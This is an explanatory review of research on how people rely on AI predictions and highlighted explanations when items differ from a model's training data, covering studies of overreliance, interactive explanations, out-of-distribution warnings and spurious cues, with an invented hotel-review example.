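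Much of the change in agreement therefore reflects the items rather than how people responded to the model. A linear classifier and a person who both count earlier arrests against a defendant will often make the same mistakes. If their mistakes overlap less for young defendants, people will agree with wrong predictions less often even if they haven't become more sceptical.

Liu and colleagues report that assistance still increased overreliance under distribution shift. On out-of-distribution biographies, all three groups with real-time assistance agreed with significantly more wrong predictions than the three groups without it. On the ICPSR data, the groups with real-time assistance agreed with significantly more wrong predictions than unaided people did. The study doesn't directly test whether people resisted bad advice more under shift. To test that, researchers should measure how much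 seeing the predicted label raised agreement with wrong predictions, and compare the increase in and out of distribution.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that the relationship between people's judgements and a model's can change from one set of items to another. Its analysis combined human and AI forecasts in a formula,

$$\hat\theta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \phi_H + \beta_2 \phi_{AI}$$

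where $\phi_H$ is the human forecast, $\phi_{AI}$ is the model's, and the $\beta$ values set how much each counts. The researchers fitted the formula on some topics and tested it on a topic they had left out. On some topics it worked less well, sometimes where the link between the two forecasts had changed a great deal. On questions about prices it worked better than a formula fitted to that topic. The paper concludes that such changes are hard to anticipate. It combined forecasts statistically and did not test how people use advice, but a person who has learned when to defer on one topic faces a similar problem on the next.

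### Interactive explanations and training alone

Liu and colleagues also suspected that ordinary highlights fail because people can't interact with them. In the interactive version of the biography task, people could delete any word and see how the prediction changed. They could also set the number of highlighted words with a slider and look up the weight of any word in the text in a searchable table. In the other tasks, people could edit facts about the defendant, such as age or type of offence.

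They first tested this over video calls with 15 people recruited through mailing lists at the University of Colorado Boulder. Participants thought aloud while working on the biographies and the ICPSR data, with interactive help on one task and static help on the other. Some barely touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One remarked, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used them on the first few examples to see where the model's answer would change, and then felt no need for them.

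The calls also showed how people used the highlights. In biographies, most looked for words that separate similar professions, such as "phd" for a professor and "surgery" for a surgeon. When judging defendants, they tended to disagree with the model when its weights contradicted their intuitions. One participant couldn't see why a violent offence should count toward keeping the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because they have more to lose, but participants did not readily think of such a reason. Others learned one pattern from the model, such as the importance of a past failure to appear in court, then overruled the model whenever its answer didn't fit.

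After the calls, Liu and colleagues added a demonstration video and a reminder to use the controls. They also cut the training examples from ten to five or six, because crowdworkers in another pilot found the training too long and difficult.

In the main experiments, interactive help did not make people more accurate than static help in any task or distribution. It did not reduce overreliance either. On the ICPSR data, the group with interactive help throughout had the highest overreliance, though the difference from the static help group was not significant. People in the interactive conditions took a median of 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the others.

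In both tasks about defendants, people with interactive help throughout were still more likely to call the real-time assistance useful than those with static help. There was no significant difference in the biography task.

Interactive help may also have drawn attention to the wrong facts. When Liu and colleagues asked ICPSR participants which three features had influenced them most, those who had used the interactive help named age and type of offence more often, and earlier convictions less often. On the COMPAS data, users of the help named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that it reinforced existing biases. Race was among the features most strongly related to the outcome in the COMPAS data, so some participants may instead have noticed a real association. The analysis was exploratory and relied on participants' own accounts.

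Training with the model's help had no detectable benefit once that help was removed, although Liu and colleagues had hoped that people would learn enough from the examples to work without it. On biographies, both groups that had help only during training were significantly less accurate than the groups with real-time assistance. In the other tasks, no condition differed from any other.

This doesn't contradict the modest gains from Lai and colleagues' tutorials, which averaged 4.6 points, because a difference of that size would have been barely detectable here. Most of those tutorials also had more examples, and they taught a task on which people started close to chance. People already know what surgeons do, so they have less to learn from five biographies.

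### Are short biographies a fair model of shift?

Training texts and real-world texts often differ in length. A company might train a model on full customer reviews and then use it on one-line comments. Liu and colleagues' split is realistic in that sense, and it is easy to reproduce. But the shift is mild, and it is hard to tell whether it hurt the model's performance at all.

A short biography contains fewer words, so any model has less to work with. A classifier trained only on short biographies might also have been right about 77% of the time on them. In that case the model's lower accuracy would reflect harder items, and training on different ones would have cost it nothing. To separate the two, researchers need to test both classifiers on the same short biographies:

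$$\text{cost of shift} = M_{\text{trained on short}} - M_{\text{trained on long}}$$

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* compares its formula's error on a left-out topic with the error of a formula fitted to that topic. No such comparison exists for the biographies or the defendants. The lack of one matters most for the defendants, because people also did worse on the out-of-distribution cases.

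Words also keep their meaning in short biographies. "Surgery" suggests a surgeon in a text of any length, so highlighting it still makes sense. Other shifts can make the same highlight misleading, as could happen with a red "Chicago" in reviews of New York hotels. Assistance stayed useful on short biographies, but it may not in cases like this.

Length also changed the share of the text that was highlighted. The program highlighted ten words in every biography unless people moved the slider. A text of 280 characters has about 47 words, so at least a fifth of it would have been coloured, compared with about a tenth of a biography twice as long. Highlights may be less useful for finding the important words when so much of the text is coloured, regardless of the model's training data.

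Recent work on text usually creates distribution shift differently. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text with one domain left out, then tested them on that domain. A harsher test used texts from a benchmark the detectors had not trained on. Accuracy fell in both cases, and training on several other benchmarks together did not restore it. One ordinary detector also remained extremely confident, giving 99.4% of 10,000 texts from left-out domains a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% of being machine-written. People shown these probabilities would get almost no hint that the texts differed from the detector's training data.

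Researchers can also measure how large a shift is. *Editable XAI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote decision rules from one part of a dataset while the model learned from another. For each of three tabular datasets, it gives the distance between the two parts in features and in answers. The house price data had the largest difference in features (0.86) and the smallest in answers (0.02), while the heart disease data had the smallest difference in features (0.30) and the largest in answers (0.31). Differences in features and in answers both count as distribution shift, but they could affect people quite differently. In Liu and colleagues' test sets, each answer was equally common on both sides of the split, so their experiments tested only a change in the items themselves.

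All of these definitions start from the model's training data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) criticises this, because an item that is unusual for a model may be ordinary for a person. In its tests with distorted images, people's accuracy was steadier across types of distortion than the models', and people's errors resembled each other's more than they resembled any model's. This supports the hope that people can catch errors under shift, at least with images. Short biographies also fit the idea, since people found them easier, but young defendants don't. This exception suggests choosing test items by how they affect both people and the model.

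### The effect of highlights under shift

None of Liu and colleagues' six groups saw the predicted label without highlights, so the gains on the biographies could have come entirely from reading the label. They cite earlier experiments for the effect of explanations alone, but those experiments used in-distribution items.

The closest test with text is *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), in which 240 people wrote rules for moderating online comments instead of judging the comments one by one. Each rule was a keyword, and the system would report any comment that contained the keyword and that the model classified as toxic. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half of the participants wrote rules for more Wikipedia comments, and the other half wrote rules for Reddit comments, on which the model was much less accurate.

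Within each half, one group saw predicted labels, one also saw highlights, and one saw both plus a list of the fifteen words that the program highlighted most often. A fourth group wrote rules without the model, and the system reported every comment containing the keyword. On Wikipedia comments, people and model together were more precise than either the model alone or the handmade rules, meaning that a larger share of the comments they reported were toxic. On Reddit comments, rules written with the model improved on the model alone but did not beat the handmade rules. Complementary performance thus appeared in-distribution but not under shift, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had expected for single decisions. This is probably because the model still made the final decision on each comment, so the results depended on how good the model was.

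The list of words shows how shift can make highlights less useful. On Wikipedia, the model was more precise on comments containing most of the fifteen words than on comments in general. On Reddit, this was true for only six of them. People who took frequent highlights as a guide to where the model was reliable would therefore have been misled more often on Reddit.

Lai and colleagues report that explanations helped people find rules more efficiently. But producing a good set of keywords is different from making a good decision about one text. With 30 people in each group, the study could detect only large differences. The comments in its two halves also came from different websites, so the model's training was not the only difference between them.

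For single decisions, the missing comparison exists only without a shift. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, used the same five professions and showed 97 people the predicted label with LIME highlights and 103 people the label alone. They focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong and measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it without help. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

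$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the five answers are equally popular. On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039), and by the published estimates it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people choose the same answer. Above that difficulty, highlights may have led people to accept more wrong predictions.

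If this pattern is real, a shift could change the effect of highlights by changing how hard the items are for the reader. Highlights would then help somewhat more on short biographies, which people found easier, and less on young defendants, whom they found harder. But the evidence is thin. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between biographies, and with only 14 biographies, one or two unusual ones could produce the trend. The same interaction was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118).

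Other experiments with biographies found no such benefit. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, report that feature explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, gave 47 people 50 biographies each and found no significant effect of highlights on overreliance. However, overreliance generally grew as people worked through the series. Among those who did all 50 in one sitting, it rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five. An experiment on shift should therefore mix items that resemble the training data with items that don't. If the unfamiliar items came last, people might seem to trust the model more under shift only because of the order.

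A direct test would show the same in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts to people with no help, with the model's label, and with both the label and highlights. It could borrow a method from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation, with a chance to revise each time. Accuracy rose after people saw the answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. If highlights had the same effect on out-of-distribution texts, people would become more confident in answers that are more often wrong.

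Such a test would need many participants. An experiment like Liu and colleagues', with 216 people in each group and ten items from each distribution, would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a change in the effect of highlights smaller than about 5.5 points. Bansal and colleagues' estimate of the entire effect of adding highlights to beer reviews was smaller than that.

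## Can people be prepared for items unlike the training data?

If people knew which items were unlike the model's training data, they could follow the model less on those and rely on it as usual elsewhere. They seem bad at this without help, and highlights don't show which items are unusual. Short messages that point out these items work better, but researchers have tested them on apartment prices and similar predictions, not on highlighted text.

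Some of this research concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking an input to its answer stays the same. In the definition that *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) gives, the distribution of inputs $x$ differs between training and use, while the distribution of answers $y$ for any given input does not:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

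In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct answers change. If people who write fake hotel reviews learned to describe the bathroom in detail, a review with such a description would be more likely to be fake than before. Under covariate shift, the inputs change and the old rule still holds, but a model can fail because it has learned only an approximation of the rule, one that works on the inputs it has seen.

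### Do people notice unfamiliar items?

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift. Lai and colleagues report that people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution items, where it was less accurate. This doesn't prove that people failed to notice the shift. Items that are unusual for the model may also be hard for people, who may be more willing to take advice when they feel unsure. Liu and colleagues found no consistent change in agreement with the model, which rose slightly on short biographies and mostly fell on young defendants.

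In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues suspected that people correct a model by much the same amount on every item. In their first experiment, people adjusted an AI's predictions for items that were either typical of its training data or outliers. The outliers needed larger adjustments. People who saw both kinds of item didn't vary their adjustments enough, and their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

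So people adjusted much better when every item needed similar treatment. When the items were mixed, people had trouble telling them apart or acting on the difference. A tool in everyday use will usually present a mixture too.

### A hotel review from New York

The linear classifier in Lai and colleagues' tutorials learned its weights from reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Suppose someone uses such a classifier on this invented review of a New York hotel: "My room was smaller than in Chicago, but very quiet for Midtown, and right on Broadway." The weights below are also invented, and positive values count toward "deceptive".

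| Word | Weight | Highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +0.9 | Dark red |
| my | +0.4 | Pale red |
| very | −0.3 | Pale green |
| on | −0.3 | Pale green |
| Midtown, Broadway | None (not in the training data) | None |
| All other words | About 0 | None |

If the constant is zero, the score is 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the classifier calls the review deceptive. If the writer had compared the room with one in Boston, another word missing from the training data, the score would be −0.2 and the classifier would call the review genuine. The decision depends on "Chicago", which in this review suggests a real traveller.

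The highlights don't reveal this problem. "Chicago" is dark red, as it would be in a review of a Chicago hotel, because its weight is the same in every review. The calculation doesn't measure how much the review resembles the training reviews. The best clues that the review comes from somewhere else are "Midtown" and "Broadway", but the classifier has no weights for them. They stay uncoloured, just like "room", which has a weight, but a small one.

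A designer could use grey to mark words that weren't in the training data. This would be a crude way to detect unfamiliar items, because reviews of Chicago hotels also contain rare names and misspellings, and a shift doesn't always bring new words. For example, the short biographies in Liu and colleagues' experiment probably had few words that the longer ones lacked.

This example is covariate shift for a person who reads the whole sentence, because the rule hasn't changed. In Chicago reviews, too, concrete comparisons suggested a real stay. For a classifier that treats each word separately, the example amounts to concept shift, because "Chicago" has changed from a sign of deception to a sign of honesty. A network like BERT processes words in context and could in principle learn to distinguish these uses of "Chicago", but reviews of Chicago hotels would contain few comparisons with Chicago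 for it to learn from.

### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

Someone who has seen "Chicago" in red on many reviews might still work out that the model would fail in New York. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used images instead of text to test whether people can find such weaknesses. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For instance, a model might learn to recognise arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray.

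Adebayo and colleagues deliberately built models with this kind of defect. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of children before puberty so that the model would associate the tag with that age group. To check that it did, they added the tag to other X-rays and measured how often the model's answer switched to that group. They called a model defective if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue they tested.

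In a separate study, 200 people judged models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. People then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Defective model, uninformed | Defective model, informed |
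|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps are the explanations most similar to highlighted words. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that someone has to name beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for uninformed people, and that only concept scores led informed people to reject a defective model.

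This is slightly harsh on the heatmaps, since people who saw them rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, which is some way from rejecting it. Telling people about possible cues did not lower the median further.

Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests without participants, heatmaps often marked the hospital tag even for models that didn't rely on it. A coloured cue is therefore weak evidence that the model will fail when the cue changes.

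*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with those from models that don't. A developer might be able to make this comparison, but a person judging hotel reviews can't, because they have only one model.

Results with text may differ. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test on text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who found that how well an attribution method works depends on the task and the kind of cue. A highlighted word is easy to see, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' heatmaps were poor at revealing a cue such as a blurred background. But people who see "Chicago" in red still have to imagine a review in which the word would mean something else. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a cue to examine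 inputs that contain it, which helps only people who already have that suspicion.

### Pointing out the unusual feature

People who are busy with a model's weights can miss an oddity even when it is in plain view. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights, such as 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The weights are comparable to signed highlights.

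In the first experiment, people practiced on ten apartments and learned their real prices. They then took a test with ten other ordinary apartments, followed by two with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of these two had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds the same amount for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom.

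People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same in a second experiment with prices closer to the US median. For the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction. People who had no model priced that apartment more accurately than people who had one.

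Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the model's weights made people worse at correcting its price for an apartment with an odd layout. The weights may have given people so much to look at that they overlooked the layout. People also had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, and those who knew the weights guessed well, so they had already written down a price that was too high. In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments on their own before hearing about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it.

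The fourth experiment tested a warning as a remedy. For two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, half of the 800 participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to consider it. The message moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated prices (p < 0.001 for both apartments). People who didn't see the message again corrected the model less if they were shown its weights, but the weights made no significant difference among people who did see it.

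The evidence that the message helped people correct the model is stronger than the evidence that it removed the harm from seeing the weights. A rough calculation from the published test statistics puts the message's change to the effect of the weights at about 2.6 standard errors for one apartment and 1.3 for the other.

The message also had advantages that an automatic warning would lack. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which feature had caused the model's error and named it. They showed the message only where the model was badly wrong, and its errors there were always in the same direction. For the New York review, an equally good message would have to point out that the writer mentions Chicago as a different city.

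### Warnings from an automatic detector

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to find unusual cases. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested several such detectors. One uses the list of numbers, $f(x)$, into which a neural network converts an input. From the training data, the detector computes the average list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. It then measures the distance from a new input to the nearest class:

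$$D(x) = \min_c \,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives a difference more weight where training items vary little. If each item is a single number, averaging 10 in training, a new value of 16 has a distance of 9 when the standard deviation is 2, but only 1 when it is 6. The detector classifies an item as unfamiliar when its distance exceeds a threshold.

Park and colleagues applied the detectors to health models for images, sounds and movement. A model that classified skin conditions was right on 92% of its own test images but 74% of those from a related collection. When they gave it photographs of ordinary faces, it classified all of them as vascular lesions. In most cases, the detectors recognised unfamiliar data with more than 95% accuracy. Park and colleagues also converted the detector's output into a confidence score, which helped people in a user study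 trust high-scoring results and disregard low-scoring ones.

People don't always act on such hints. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed incorrect recommendations even when shown information that indicated very low system confidence. They had the expertise to understand this information and could do the task correctly most of the time without the model. The paper recommends showing a few relevant facts about the system rather than many.

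The best figures on warnings for unfamiliar items come from the second experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Warning people that an item's features were outliers brought their answers 35% closer to the best possible prediction, on average. Endorsements, which told people that an item was typical of the training data, brought their answers 28% closer, and using both messages brought them 49% closer. In a third experiment, the messages also worked for items only just outside the training range.

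These effects are large, but much of the original problem remains. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, people given a mixture of items would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people given only one kind.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. Two of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested use a threshold that 5% of ordinary items exceed. Suppose such a detector also catches 95% of unfamiliar items, and 20 in every 1,000 reviews are unfamiliar. It will flag 19 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its warnings will be about unfamiliar reviews. People who see many false warnings may stop reading them. If half of the reviews were unfamiliar ones from New York, 95% of the warnings would be right.

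Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar items would not identify which of the model's answers are wrong. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a system with an adjustable threshold for handing unfamiliar cases to a person. This helps only if the person is better than the model on those cases. Handing all of Liu and colleagues' short biographies to unaided people would have lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while handing over the cases of young defendants in the pretrial release task would have raised it by 0.9 points. It is safer to warn people to think again than to tell them to ignore the model.

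Endorsements may also have a drawback. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction looks confident. A message that an item is familiar could have the same effect, even though the model still makes mistakes on familiar items. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the best arrangement automates the cases where the AI is confident and leaves the uncertain ones to people. This wouldn't be safe under distribution shift if the model stayed confident on unfamiliar items, as some detectors of machine-written text do.

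None of these experiments combined a warning with highlighted words. The combination could work differently, because highlights draw attention away from the warning. A reader who learns that a review is unlike the training data still sees "Chicago" in dark red, and may need to be told to doubt that particular highlight. The apartment experiments suggest that a message naming the unusual feature can overcome the distraction, but a program that only measures a review's distance from the training data can't produce such a message.

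### A general lesson or examples from the new setting

The easiest remedy is to teach people once, in advance, that models may do worse on unfamiliar data. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) examined lessons in machine learning as a way to influence how people use a model. A lesson doesn't tell people which items are unfamiliar, so they can rely less on the model for those items only if they recognise them on their own. The results of *Warnings and Endorsements* suggest that many people can't, or that they don't act on it when they do.

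Other general interventions have mostly reduced reliance without making it more selective. He, Bharos and Gadiraju designed the debugging exercise in *To Err Is AI!* partly because a model's stated accuracy means little on data from an unknown distribution. They hoped that a critical attitude would protect people, but the exercise did not provide that protection.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three interventions on people who received advice from a language model. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities in images, first alone and then with the advice. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. The experiment didn't involve distribution shift.

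A lesson would probably work better if it described the training data. A single sentence like "The model learned from reviews of 20 Chicago hotels" could help a reader spot the New York review immediately. Such a description would be less useful for a shift that people can't easily see, such as a change in how the writers of fake reviews choose their words.

Designers could also train people on examples from the new setting. No experiment described here has tested this for highlighted text under distribution shift, though Mozannar and colleagues had some success with examples that showed where a model was weak. An example could show a genuine New York review with "Chicago" in red, followed by the correct answer and the reason the word is misleading. People would then learn which highlight to doubt, which they can't learn from a general lesson or a distance-based warning.

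But a few examples can't show how much worse the model has become. Suppose it is right on 86.3% of Chicago reviews and 70% of New York reviews. If people saw ten Chicago reviews, the model would get three or more wrong about 15% of the time. If they saw ten New York reviews, it would get at most one wrong about as often. People could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model's accuracy, so the examples should focus on words whose meaning has changed.

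Examples also take the most work to prepare, because somebody has to establish the correct answers. A careful reader may be able to do this for topics or professions, but for hotel reviews somebody has to find out who really stayed at the hotel. A warning system needs only the New York reviews themselves, without the correct answers. And a developer who has collected enough correct answers can retrain the model on them, which would correct the weight it gives "Chicago" so that readers don't have to allow for it.
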